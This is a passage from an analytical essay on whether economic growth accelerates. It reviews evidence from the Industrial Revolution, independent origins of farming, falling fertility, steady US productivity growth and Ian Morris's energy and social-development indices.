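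Naudé assumes that the Industrial Revolution took six steps: a large enough population, enough knowledge and skill, a shift towards smaller and better-educated families, suitable institutions, a culture of growth, and cheap energy. He dates the last step to about 1700 because world GDP figures from that year onwards best fit a power law. Estimates exist for 1600 and 1700 but not for the years between, so the date depends partly on which years have data.

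Naudé's model, which assumes six steps, fits the data poorly. When he fits GDP between year 1 and 1700 to t^k, he gets a k of 0.6, or about one step. He then keeps the six-step assumption and reconstructs the GDP figures to match it, which lowers the estimate for 1500 from $583 billion to $542 billion. The reconstructed series can't serve as evidence for six steps because he assumed six steps to create it.

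A more basic problem with the comparison is that Carter's formula gives the probability that an event has happened, not the size of an economy. The value of k also depends heavily on the start date. Naudé uses year 1. Starting 300,000 years ago, with the first modern humans, would give a k of about 220 from the same GDP figures. One of the six steps also comes too late, because families in the richest countries began having fewer children only in the late nineteenth century, well after growth had sped up.

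The Industrial Revolution may still have required several rare conditions to come together, in which case the long wait before it is weak evidence about when another acceleration will come. But population and knowledge, the first two steps on Naudé's list, build up gradually in most growth theories and don't depend on a lucky event. His list therefore combines the effects of scale with those of chance, and the model can't separate them.

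### What one country's history can show

Britain's acceleration took about two centuries, which shows that an acceleration can be gradual even where it starts. The slow industrial transition in Hanson's model therefore can't be due only to countries industrialising at different times.

Britain's industrialisation is a single case, so it can't show which causes were necessary. Britain had coal, high wages, skilled craftsmen, a strong Parliament and growing overseas trade together, so the effect of removing any one of them can be studied only in a model. The case also can't show whether another country would have industrialised a century later without Britain's example, because other countries could soon copy British machines.

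The Industrial Revolution also gives little guidance on how long another acceleration would take. British growth depended on how fast people could raise children, sink mines, build machines and train workers, and a different technology could have different limits. The early signs might be just as hard to recognize, though, as they were in Britain, where growth in output per person slowed from 0.8% a year in the late seventeenth century to 0.2% in the early eighteenth, a few decades before the Industrial Revolution.

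## Where past transitions began and how they spread

The Industrial Revolution gives us only one independent case, but people took up farming separately in several parts of the world, some of which had no contact with one another for thousands of years.

### Regions that rising seas separated

Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, nearly ending contact between the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Kremer (1993) used this separation as a natural experiment. If all five regions started with the same technology and population density, the larger ones had more people. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should then have had more advanced technology by 1500.

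The table shows his estimates for 1500, along with the population densities his model predicts.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | matched by design |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
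| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island had died out. If land area had no bearing on technology, the four remaining regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order.

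To make his predictions, Kremer assumed that every region started with 0.031 people per square kilometre and set research productivity so that the model matched the Old World. In the model, small regions then barely grow over 11,500 years, which fits Australia and Tasmania. But the model predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. It also implies that a population of one billion would grow by 3.35% a year, nearly seven times the rate in Kremer's regressions on world population.

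Kremer suggests that the starting population may have been higher, and that sub-Saharan Africa had too little contact across the Sahara to count as part of the Old World. Together, these changes raise the model's predicted density for the Americas to about 0.2 people per square kilometre. He calls his assumptions "heroic" and is surprised that such a crude model does this well.

### What else differs between large and small regions

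Four regions are a very small sample, and the evidence from population density is weaker than the odds of 1 in 24 suggest. The range of density estimates for Tasmania includes the figure for Australia, so density clearly ranks only three regions, which would fall in the right order by chance 1 time in 6. The odds of 1 in 24 depend on ranking Tasmanian technology below Australian technology.

Archaeologists disagree about why Tasmanians had fewer tools. One theory is that a small population has fewer experts to learn from and gradually loses difficult skills. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) replies that bone points are the only tools Tasmanians are known to have abandoned. Bone points were easier to make than the woven baskets and seaworthy canoes that Tasmanians made later. This is a good objection to the theory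 of lost skills, but it matters less for Kremer's ranking, because Australians could have pulled ahead by inventing more after the separation, even if Tasmanians lost nothing.

Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation for complex technology. Only two found that larger populations had more complex technology. But small societies can borrow tools from their neighbours, so their own population may not reflect how many inventors they learn from. Kremer's comparison mostly avoids this problem because its regions were isolated.

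Models and experiments don't settle the matter either. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen 2012) found that the main model of skill loss in Tasmania largely held when its assumptions were changed. In the 2016 paper's simulations, where children learn only from a parent, population size made no difference. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which people's paper planes flew further over successive rounds when they could study one earlier design, but not when they could study two or four, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

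A more serious problem for Kremer's test is that larger regions also have more climates and wild species. *Prehistoric Plant Exploitation and Domestication* suggests that some wild plants were especially easy to domesticate, since people on different continents independently domesticated similar species. A larger region is more likely to contain such plants, whatever its population.

Climate could also have put one region far ahead of another. Matranga, in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, finds that an extra 8°C difference between summer and winter temperatures is associated with adopting farming about 1,500 years earlier. More than half of Australia is desert. We would therefore expect Kremer's ranking whether population, the number of useful species, or the variety of climates drove progress.

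Kremer also found that population growth rose with population in Europe, China and India separately, and that the relationship was statistically significant in India by 1600 and in China by 1750. These cases are less independent than the isolated regions, because the three exchanged crops and techniques throughout the period.

### Where farming began

*Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (Larson, Piperno and colleagues, 2014) lists at least 11 regions where people independently domesticated plants or animals. Matranga uses a stricter list of seven. The table gives approximate dates for eight of the best-known regions.

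| Region | Early domesticated species | Years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Fertile Crescent (Middle East) | wheat, barley | 11,500 |
| Mexico | squash, then maize | 10,000, then 9,000 |
| China | rice, millet | 9,000 |
| New Guinea highlands | – | 9,000–6,000 |
| Indus Valley | zebu cattle | 8,000–7,500 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | sorghum, pearl millet, yams | 5,000–4,000 |
| Northern South America | – | 5,000–4,000 or earlier |
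| Eastern North America | sunflower, little barley | 5,000–3,800 |

The dates for China, New Guinea, Africa and South America come from Memorial University's *Vavilov Centers of Origin* (2021), those for Mexico from *Future-Proofing Agriculture*, and the one for the Indus Valley from *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*. The South American date is probably too late, because *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* reports that maize from Mexico had already arrived there about 6,500 years ago.

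The list is still changing. *Unravelling domestication* reports new plant remains suggesting that some crops, including the grain t'ef, originated in the Ethiopian highlands. It is also hard to tell an independent start from one inspired by neighbours. The safest comparison is between the Old World and the Americas, because they had no contact when farming began.

These dates mark the first domesticated species, and people often took thousands of years to depend on them. In South Asia, the earliest domestic rice is about 9,000 years old, but people did not depend fully on farming until less than 4,000 years ago.

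### What the clustering suggests

Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, yet all seven inventions of farming on Matranga's list fall within about 7,000 years. People reached the Americas late, so a fair test leaves out the three American cases. If the other four had happened at random times over the 200,000 years, the chance of them all falling within 7,000 years would be about 1 in 6,000, so some shared cause must have made farming more likely everywhere.

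The obvious candidate is the change in climate at the end of the last ice age. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) propose that farming was impossible before that change. Matranga objects that some places near the Equator had suitable climates for tens of thousands of years without developing farming, and argues that stronger seasons triggered it. Both explanations involve a worldwide change in climate.

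After the change, farming began at different times in different regions. Larson and colleagues find one cluster of domestications between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago and another between 7,000 and 4,000 years ago. Australians still lived by foraging in 1500. So farming was likely once conditions allowed it, but in any given region it could take many thousands of years to start, or might not start at all.

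The dates are also evidence against population size as the main reason why farming began when it did. People in Mexico grew squash only about 1,500 years after the first farmers in the Fertile Crescent, although the Americas were less than half the size of the Old World and had been settled much more recently. Under Kremer's model, the gap should have been much longer.

The eleven origins count as fewer than eleven cases for forecasting, because they shared a trigger and so are not independent, and because most regions lack good evidence on how much growth changed. Still, they show that a major transition need not depend on one lucky inventor or one unusual society.

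### Why industry has only one origin

Industrial growth began independently only once, in Britain. This may be because it was very unlikely, or because Britain's example spread before others had time to start on their own.

Farming spread so slowly that distant regions had thousands of years to invent it for themselves. By 1800, ships could carry machines and engineers across an ocean in weeks or months. A country fifty years away from industrialising without help would probably have copied Britain before then, so the fact that industrialisation began only in Britain is weak evidence about how likely it was.

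### How fast farming and industry spread

Archaeologists have dated the first farming at about 750 sites in Europe and the Middle East. Matranga reports that farming spread into Europe from the Fertile Crescent at about one kilometre a year. Maize seems to have spread at a similar speed, taking about 2,500 years to cover the roughly 3,000 kilometres from Mexico to South America.

DNA evidence suggests that farming spread through Europe more by migration than by imitation. Kremer notes that immigrants from the continent brought farming to Britain around 4000 BCE, about 1,500 years after the sea cut Britain off, and that later immigrants brought metalworking. The mix may have been different elsewhere. In a 2017 version of his paper, Matranga says farming spread through intermarriage, conquest and imitation.

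Farming took thousands of years to reach most of the world. In Matranga's data, it began about 4,700 years ago in the average place that was warm and wet enough for it, almost 7,000 years after the first farmers.

Industry spread much faster, but unevenly. Belgium and the United States had mechanised factories within a few decades of Britain. Japan began to industrialise about a century after Britain, and much of Asia and Africa took longer still. People could copy a machine without waiting for settlers, but they still needed capital, skills, transport and a government that allowed it.

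### Adding fast and slow regions together

Uneven spread affects how we should read world totals. Roodman notes that if two groups grow at the same rate, their total grows at that rate too. This is not true when the rates differ. Christiano suggested that a world total can appear to jump because a small, fast-growing group has become a large part of it.

Suppose one region produces 1% of world output, and its output doubles every 10 years, which is growth of 7.2% a year. Output in the rest of the world doubles every 100 years, which is growth of 0.7% a year. World growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by each part's share of output.

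| Year | Fast region's output | Rest of the world's output | Fast region's share | World growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 8 | 122 | 6% | 1.1% |
| 60 | 64 | 150 | 30% | 2.6% |
| 90 | 512 | 185 | 73% | 5.5% |

World growth becomes seven times as fast in 90 years, although each of the two parts grows at a constant rate. The arithmetic is the same as in Hanson's plain sum of growth modes, except that the sum here is over places instead of ways of producing.

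As in the earlier two-mode example, the totals look hyperbolic, so a researcher who had only them could easily draw the wrong conclusion. With only one figure per century, as in much of the ancient record, growth would appear to rise from 0.7% a year in the century before year 0 to 2.5% in the next century and 7.0% in the one after.

The world total also gives little early warning of a transition. By year 30 the fast region's economy has doubled three times, but world growth has risen by only a third of a percentage point. Unusually fast growth in a small place or industry would be a better early sign.

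World totals can hide accelerations too. Suppose 20 equally populous regions each have a farming boom like the average one in Europe, with growth of 0.172% a year for 420 years, and each boom starts when the previous one ends. Only one region is booming at any time, so the booms add less than 0.01 percentage points to annual world growth, and the world series is almost flat.

Real regions also change their growth rates as they copy one another. If the slow region in the first example adopted the fast region's methods in year 60 and immediately matched its growth, world growth would jump from 2.6% to 7.2%. Researchers can't distinguish such a change from the effect of adding together regions that grow at different rates by using world totals alone, so they need separate figures for each region. For most of the farming era, those figures are even less reliable than the world totals.

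### What happened to late adopters

Many foragers never got the chance to adopt farming gradually. According to Matranga's 2017 version, farmers eventually confined them to isolated or inhospitable places, and that expansion accounts for much of today's distribution of languages and ethnic groups. In the Americas and Australia, which had been isolated for longest, renewed contact led to conquest and devastating epidemics.

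Countries that industrialised late often grew faster than Britain ever had, because they could use technology that already existed. Roodman gives Japan as an example of this catch-up growth, which slowed as its income approached that of the richest economies. Population shows a similar pattern. In Kremer's data, Europe's population never grew by more than about 0.9% a year between 1750 and 1975, while India's grew by 2.2% a year after 1950 and China's by 1.4%.

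Catch-up growth therefore made the world's acceleration larger and later than the acceleration in the countries where industry began. Hanson bases his industrial doubling time of 15 years on the world economy's fast growth after 1950, when many countries were adopting several generations of technology at once. That growth rate overstates how fast an economy can grow when it has to invent its next technology itself.

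## Falling fertility and steady frontier growth since the late nineteenth century

Data from modern censuses and national accounts do not fit a simple accelerating curve. Population growth slowed sharply after the 1960s, and US income per person has grown at a nearly steady rate for two centuries.

### How far births have fallen

World population growth peaked at 2.3% a year in 1963, according to the current annual series reported by Our World in Data. Older United Nations estimates put the peak at about 2.1% in the late 1960s. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, gives 0.83% for 2026. If income per person grows as fast as before, the fall from 2.3% to 0.83% lowers the growth of world output by about 1.5 percentage points.

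Births per woman worldwide, which had halved to 2.47 by the late 2010s, have kept falling. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the figure at 2.25 for 2024, and Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* puts it at about 2.2 for 2026. The replacement rate, which a population needs to keep its size in the long run, is about 2.1 births per woman, or slightly more where many children die young. According to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, two thirds of people live in countries with fertility below the replacement rate.

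Population keeps growing for decades after births fall, because earlier growth left many young adults who are still having children. The United Nations attributes 79% of the growth it expects by 2054 to this momentum. It projects a peak of 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s and gives an 80% chance that the peak will come this century, up from about 30% in its projections a decade earlier.

The peak could come much sooner. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that world fertility is probably already below replacement, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Their model has population peaking at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻, *新研究* (2026). Both forecasts start from nearly the same birth rate, so most of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about future birth rates. The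 United Nations expects a slight rebound in countries with very low birth rates. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick separated each country's own trend from the worldwide one and found that 219 of the 236 country trends were falling and none was levelling off.

### Why parents had fewer children

The demographic transition is the long shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. It usually starts with falling death rates. Birth rates stay high for a while, so population grows quickly until parents start having fewer children. In a Malthusian economy richer parents had more children, so economists need to explain why this pattern reversed.

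Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, explain it by the rising value of schooling. Their model has five steps:

1. A larger population produces ideas faster, as in Kremer's model.
2. While technology changes slowly, children can learn their work by watching their parents, and schooling adds little. Parents near subsistence use extra income to raise more children.
3. Eventually technology changes so fast that what parents know goes out of date within a generation. Schooling helps children cope with new methods, so parents start to provide it.
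4. Educated children speed up technical progress when they grow up, which makes schooling still more valuable.
5. Faster progress also raises parents' incomes. At first the extra income has the larger effect, and families have more children as well as better-educated ones. Later the value of schooling has the larger effect, and families shrink.

The trade-off comes from limited time:

children per parent = share of time spent on children / (basic time per child + schooling time per child)

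For simplicity, each child in the model has one parent, so one child per parent keeps the population constant. Suppose a parent spends 20% of working life on children and each child takes up 10%. The parent then has two children, and the population doubles every generation. If schooling each child takes another 10%, the parent has only one child, and population growth stops.

In the model, once parents are clearly above subsistence, the share of time they spend on children no longer depends on their income. Higher pay makes children easier to afford, but it also means that parents give up more pay for each hour they spend on them, and these effects cancel out. Faster technical progress therefore makes families smaller, while higher income alone does not change their size.

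Falling fertility breaks one link in the feedback loop, because extra output no longer leads to more people. The change was gradual in Western Europe, where population grew 40% as fast as total output between 1820 and 1870, and 20% as fast between 1929 and 1990.

Galor (2011), in *The Demographic Transition*, compares this theory with two simpler ones, that higher income or falling child mortality made families smaller. He dates the start of the fertility decline to the same decade across Western Europe, although in 1870 income per person was $3,190 in England, $1,840 in Germany and only about a third of the English level in Finland. If higher income had caused the decline, it should have started in the richest countries first. Falling child mortality doesn't fit the timing either, because death rates in England began to fall in the 1730s, about 140 years before the sharp fall in births.

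Schooling fits the timing better. In England and Wales, the average rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 5.2 years for those born in 1852–1856 and 9.1 years for those born around 1900. The birth rate among women of childbearing age in England fell by 29% between the 1870s and the first decade of the twentieth century. But comparing dates can't rule out that neighbouring countries changed together because new ideas about family size spread between them.

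The theory explains recent decades less well. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the surprising part of the fall in fertility is in poorer countries and among poorer, less educated women, and that none of the usual explanations accounts for it. They conjecture that modern life in general makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. The cause matters less for economic growth than whether births stay low, because the loop stays broken as long as richer societies don't have more children.

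### The biological limit

Population growth would soon have stopped accelerating even if parents had wanted large families. If every woman had eight children who all survived, and generations were 28 years apart, the population would quadruple each generation, growing about 5% a year. The world's population probably couldn't grow much faster than that.

On von Foerster's curve, population growth exceeds 5% a year from 2007 onwards. Actual growth never reached half that rate, because smaller families ended the acceleration about 40 years before biological limits on reproduction would have.

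The limit applies only to the number of people, so income per person can keep rising faster if something other than population speeds up technical progress.

### Two centuries at 1.7% a year

Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. At that rate, it doubles about every 41 years and reaches 29 times its starting level after two centuries. Booms and depressions pushed income off this path for years at a time, but it returned. Americans adopted electricity, cars and computers over the same period, and none of them changed the long-run average much.

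Growth in total output has been less steady. If income per person had grown at its average rate throughout, the fall in US population growth since the 1820s would have slowed total output growth from about 4.6% to 2.4% a year.

The United States was also not the most productive economy for the whole period, so Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, uses British figures before 1900. Broadberry estimates that British output per person grew only 0.6% to 0.8% a year for most of the nineteenth century. If one follows the leading economy instead of a single country, frontier growth roughly doubled around 1900. Growth has been steadier since then, though this is a shorter period to draw evidence from.

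Economists have at least four ways of reading this record, and they lead to very different forecasts even without AI.

### A stable growth mode

In Hanson's reading, which is the simplest, income per person keeps growing by about 1.7% a year until another growth mode replaces industry. If population shrank by 0.5% a year, total output would still grow by about 1.2% a year.

The main evidence for steady frontier growth is the American record, in which the growth rate has stayed roughly constant. It is hard to explain why growth should be constant. In most growth models, it stays constant only if one parameter has an exact value. For example, each percentage improvement in technology may have to be exactly as easy as the one before. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, calls this a "knife-edge" condition and finds no good evidence that it holds.

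Horii's alternative starts from how statisticians measure growth. They value the output of two consecutive years at the same prices, calculate the percentage change, and link these changes into a long series. The series can therefore grow steadily without steady growth in the quantity of any particular good.

The table illustrates this with made-up numbers. A new good appears every 40 years. Each good becomes cheaper and sells more as it ages, and after three periods people stop buying it.

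| Good introduced | Quantity last period | Quantity this period | Price this period | Last period's output at this price | This period's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This period | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Last period | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Two periods ago | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Three periods ago | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 18 | 40 |

Measured output rises from 18 to 40 over 40 years, or 2.0% a year. In the next period every good moves down one row, and output again grows 2.0% a year. This growth can continue forever, even though people always buy one unit of the newest good, four of the next and five of the oldest.

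Horii thinks such growth can be real. A rich person 200 years ago had almost no effective medicines, and many people today would refuse to go back to that time for any amount of money. The theory shows that steady growth needs less of a coincidence than economists had assumed, but it doesn't show that its mechanism is why American growth was steady. It also assumes a constant population. If the population kept shrinking, fewer people would be developing new goods, so presumably these would arrive more slowly and growth would fall.

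### More and more researchers

Growth may instead have stayed steady because research effort rose fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested this in 2020 by comparing research effort with progress in individual industries. According to Horii, they found diminishing returns in almost all of them, so improving products at a constant percentage rate took more and more research. Charles Jones's figures on computer chips and crops, described earlier, show the same pattern.

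With Jones's difficulty of 3 for the US economy, the number of researchers must grow by 3% a year, doubling every 23 years, to keep technology improving by 1% a year. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only while the share of people doing research rises, and that share has a limit.

Jones's equation also forecasts when the limit arrives. Suppose technology is improving by 1% a year and the number of researchers then stops growing. After a century, technology would be 59% better and improving by only 0.25% a year. If the number of researchers instead shrank by 1% a year, technology would never get more than 59% better.

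This reading has the best evidence on the inputs to growth, since the number of researchers multiplied while growth did not speed up. But how much research productivity fell depends on how it is measured. If each researcher keeps adding the same absolute amount to technology, research can still look less productive, because that amount is a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances.

### A pause in a longer acceleration

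Roodman's models hardly ever produce steady growth. He can't completely rule out that the past century or two is a temporary departure from accelerating growth, and he says it could also be the start of a lasting slowdown.

Growth can accelerate even as new ideas get harder to find, so that difficulty doesn't refute this view by itself. But the view lacks a working feedback loop. Roodman's fitted equation uses only total output and doesn't include population separately, so it predicts faster growth even if the number of people falls. That prediction is hard to believe unless something substitutes for people.

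The evidence that the slowdown is only a pause comes mostly from before 1960, when world growth did speed up over the long run. Growth has fallen short of that accelerating trend since then, and the supposed pause covers most of the period with reliable national accounts.

### Growth by constant amounts

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) argue in *Is Growth Additive?* that total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. TFP is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.)

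Since 1947, US productivity has risen each year by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. That was a growth rate of 2.5% at first, half that after 40 years, when productivity had doubled, and about 1% after 60 years.

The clearest test uses only data from 1947 to 1983 to predict productivity from 1984 to 2019. With these round numbers, productivity reaches 2.8 in 2019 if it grows by a constant amount each year, and about 3.6 if it grows by a constant percentage. Both models fit the data up to 1983 about equally well, but the actual path after that stayed close to the lower forecast. On this reading, yearly gains did not shrink during the American productivity slowdown that economists have puzzled over for decades.

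Other evidence points the same way:

- **Other countries.** Philippon compared the two models in 23 countries. Over ten years, the errors of the percentage model were 30% to 60% larger. Even in Taiwan, whose growth economists often call a miracle, productivity rose along a roughly straight line.
- **Volatility.** Percentage growth in US productivity was more than three times as variable before the Second World War as after it. The yearly changes in absolute terms varied about as much in both periods.
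- **Professional forecasts.** Jones and colleagues find that professional forecasters' long-range predictions look much more like constant amounts than constant percentages.

The comparison includes only two main models, though, and Jones and colleagues accept that they can't reject something in between. If TFP grows by constant amounts, the yearly gain in income still gets larger in dollars, even as the percentage growth rate falls towards zero, because more productive economies build more machines. With capital earning 30% of income, a 1% rise in TFP eventually raises output per hour by about 1.4%.

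The size of the yearly step changes only rarely. In British output per person, Philippon finds one break between 1650 and 1700, when growth became positive, and another around 1830. In US productivity since 1890, he finds a single break around 1930. He links these breaks to general-purpose technologies, inventions that many industries can use and build on, such as electricity. The British breaks fall close to the dates that Crafts and Mills chose by eye.

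On this reading, growth slows in percentage terms until another such technology arrives. Horii points out that growth can last only if each new step size is much larger than the one before. Three breaks in three centuries are too few to show whether that will continue.

The model doesn't include population, so it gives no direct forecast for a shrinking world population. Jones and colleagues suggest that past discoveries make new ones neither easier nor harder in absolute terms. If so, yearly gains should have grown with the number of researchers, but they have been roughly constant since about 1950. To explain this, Jones and colleagues argue that official research figures miss much of the work that goes into innovation. Alternatively, ideas may have become harder to find even in absolute terms. In either case, fewer researchers would probably mean smaller gains.

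### How far apart the forecasts are

Each reading in the table starts from productivity growth of 1% a year, with no new general-purpose technology. The two rows on harder ideas use a difficulty of 3.

| Reading | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Total rise over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable mode | 1.0% | 1.0% | 170% |
| Constant amounts | 0.67% | 0.50% | 100% |
| Harder ideas, constant number of researchers | 0.40% | 0.25% | 59% |
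| Harder ideas, researchers shrinking by 1% a year | 0.28% | 0.13% | 43% |

Roodman's pause has no row because it has no predicted end date. The other rows are hard to tell apart for a decade or two, since a few good or bad years can hide a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point. My guess is one of the middle rows, because the percentage rate of productivity growth has been falling.

### Electricity and computers as cases without acceleration

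General-purpose technologies are also the best evidence against expecting another acceleration soon. Electricity and computers reached nearly every industry and changed how most people work, yet income per person in the United States kept growing at about its old average rate. Hanson's list of growth modes omits such cases. Counting steam power as a success and electricity, the car engine and the computer as failures would give one acceleration from four technologies, and a longer list of inventions would lower that proportion.

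One reply is that growth might have fallen without these major inventions. If ideas keep getting harder to find, just keeping growth steady takes a series of them. That is plausible, but it doesn't help the case for acceleration much, because the next invention might also only keep growth steady.

Electricity may have sped up growth somewhat. Jones and colleagues estimate that the absolute yearly gain in US productivity more than tripled between the early 1930s and 1950. But productivity was already much higher by then, so percentage growth rose only from about 1.5% to 2%, and it has gradually declined since the 1970s. Computers produced no comparable increase in either measure.

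The stronger reply is that none of these technologies restored the feedback loop in which higher output supported more people, who then produced more ideas. A richer economy could buy more motors and computers, but it still needed people to think of uses for them, and greater wealth no longer led to more people. We therefore can't infer from electricity and computers what would happen if an economy could turn its output into more researchers. They are a fair guide to any technology that helps researchers without replacing them, because the number of people would still limit how fast new ideas arrive.

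## Energy use, social-development scores and lists of evolutionary milestones

Besides growth in GWP, researchers have looked for acceleration in how much energy people use, how complex their societies are, and how quickly major turning points have followed one another. Some of these measures don't require putting a money value on the distant past.

### Energy per person since the ice age

In *Social Development*, the historian Ian Morris (2010) estimated energy capture, his term for all the energy that people take from their surroundings as food, animal feed, fuel and raw materials. He measured it in kilocalories per person per day. People need to eat about 2,000 to 2,700 kilocalories a day, so most of the growth since the ice age has come from other uses, such as heating, building and machines.

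Morris compares a "West" that began in the Middle East with an "East" that began in China. At each date he uses only the richest part of each region. In the West this was Italy under the Roman Empire, north-western Europe around 1800 and the United States in 2000. The table gives his Western figures, with growth rates calculated from them.

| Date | Energy per person per day (kilocalories) | Growth per year since the previous date |
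|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE (foragers) | 4,000 | – |
| 6000 BCE | 7,000 | 0.007% |
| 3000 BCE | 12,000 | 0.018% |
| 1 CE (Roman peak) | 31,000 | 0.032% |
| 1500 | 27,000 | −0.009% |
| 1800 | 38,000 | 0.11% |
| 1900 | 92,000 | 0.89% |
| 2000 | 230,000 | 0.92% |

Growth in energy use per person accelerated sharply only with industrialization. It sped up slowly after farming began, then stopped for more than 1,500 years. In 1700, energy use per person was only 3% above its Roman peak. The lack of a jump with farming is unsurprising in a Malthusian economy, because this measure leaves out population growth.

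Morris's early energy figures are too rough to date a change. From 13,000 to 6000 BCE, they either rise by 500 kilocalories or stay the same in each millennium. He took his starting points from a 1971 diagram by the geoscientist Earl Cook, who gave no sources.

The long plateau depends on Morris's Roman figure of 31,000 kilocalories, which he reached by guessing how much to add for everything except food. Estimates based on Roman GDP put energy use in Italy at no more than about 12,700 kilocalories, but Morris thinks they leave out most of the wood, building materials and other goods that Romans used. He points to large houses, a rubbish dump in Rome with the remains of 25 million pots, and counts of shipwrecks and lead pollution that peak between about 100 BCE and 200 CE. This is good evidence that the Roman economy rose and then declined, but it isn't enough to determine the number of kilocalories.

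Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, uses the same series to argue against economists who say that little happened before 1800. He thinks growth sped up with ploughs, the first governments, trade between continents after 1600 and fossil fuels, though with long interruptions. His figures show that people in 1800 used far more energy than foragers, but he also describes a ceiling that farming societies pressed against for nearly 2,000 years. This is closer to Garfinkel's picture of irregular growth below a limit than to a smoothly accelerating curve.

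Fuel records provide firmer evidence for the industrial acceleration. According to Smil's *Energy and Civilization* (2017), world coal output rose from 10 million tonnes in 1810 to a billion in 1910, or 4.7% a year. Energy from fossil fuels then grew 14-fold in the twentieth century, or 2.7% a year. These figures overstate the growth of total energy use, because coal partly replaced wood and muscle. Morris estimates that fossil energy per person rose almost sixfold in the nineteenth century, while total energy per person rose only 2.4-fold.

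### Overlapping growth curves

The ecologist Mauricio Lima, who also led the radiocarbon study of population growth in eight world regions, examines world energy use since 1800 in *Human Population, Power, and CO2 Dynamics* (2026). Lima plots 1 divided by each series, which would fall in a straight line if the series followed a hyperbola with a B of 1.

Power, the world's energy use per unit of time, follows such a line from 1800 to 1970, and population follows one until 1980. Both lines then become much flatter. The fitted singularities were in 1987 for power and 2018 for population, so both dates have passed.

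For the later decades, Lima fits S-shaped curves, which rise quickly and then level off. The curves level off at 38.8 terawatts of power, about twice the 2017 level, and at 12.1 billion people. The population limit is weakly supported because Lima fits a three-parameter curve to only four figures, one for each decade from 1990 to 2020.

Lima explains growth as a series of S-curves. More energy raises the number of people the world can support, population grows towards the new limit, and a further increase in energy raises the limit again. A line drawn along the top of many such curves can look like a hyperbola, even though each curve levels off. This combines features of the single-curve and separate-mode models. Growth keeps accelerating only if a new curve starts before the last one flattens, and Lima's model can't predict when the next curve will start because it takes actual power use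 as an input.

### Morris's index of social development

Morris included his energy figures in an index of social development, which he defines as a society's ability to get things done. The index has four parts: energy capture, the size of the largest city (his measure of organisation), war-making capacity and information technology. For each part, the region that scored highest in 2000 gets 250 points, and all other scores are scaled in proportion. The United States used 230,000 kilocalories per person in 2000, so 38,000 in 1800 is worth about 41 points.

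| Western score | 1 CE | 1800 | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 33.8 | 41.4 | 100.3 | 250.0 |
| Largest city | 9.4 | 8.4 | 61.8 | 156.4 |
| War-making | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| Information technology | 0.04 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 250.0 |
| Total | 43.3 | 50.6 | 170.2 | 906.4 |

Before 1800 the index adds little to the energy series, because energy makes up more than three quarters of the Western total at every date. City size shows a similar plateau. The largest Western city was slightly smaller in 1800 than in Roman times, and Morris suggests that no city could grow much beyond a million people without fossil fuels.

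War-making and information technology account for two thirds of the rise in Morris's social-development score between 1900 and 2000, and the scores for both are based on guesses. Morris calls his figure of a 50-fold increase in war-making capacity over the twentieth century a "guesstimate" and thinks 100-fold is just as plausible.

For information technology, Morris multiplies a score for reading and number skills by a score for the available technology. In 2000 the skills score is 100 and the technology score is 2.5, which gives 250 points. In 1900 they are about 64 and 0.05, which gives 3.2. The total rises 78-fold, but better skills contribute a factor of only 1.6. The other factor of 50 is Morris's own judgment of how much more powerful electronic media are than the telegraph and telephone. He rejects Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power for a given cost, as a guide because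 it would make the score for 1970 too small to measure.

Without these two parts, the index covers only energy and city size, and its growth slows from 1.2% a year in the nineteenth century to 0.9% in the twentieth. Growth in the full index rises from 1.2% to 1.7%. The apparent acceleration after 1900 therefore comes entirely from the two least certain scores.

The index's growth also depends on the choice of 2000 as the year in which the best score in each part is worth 250 points. If the parts of the Western score had equal weight in 1900 instead, the index would grow 33-fold over the following century instead of fivefold.

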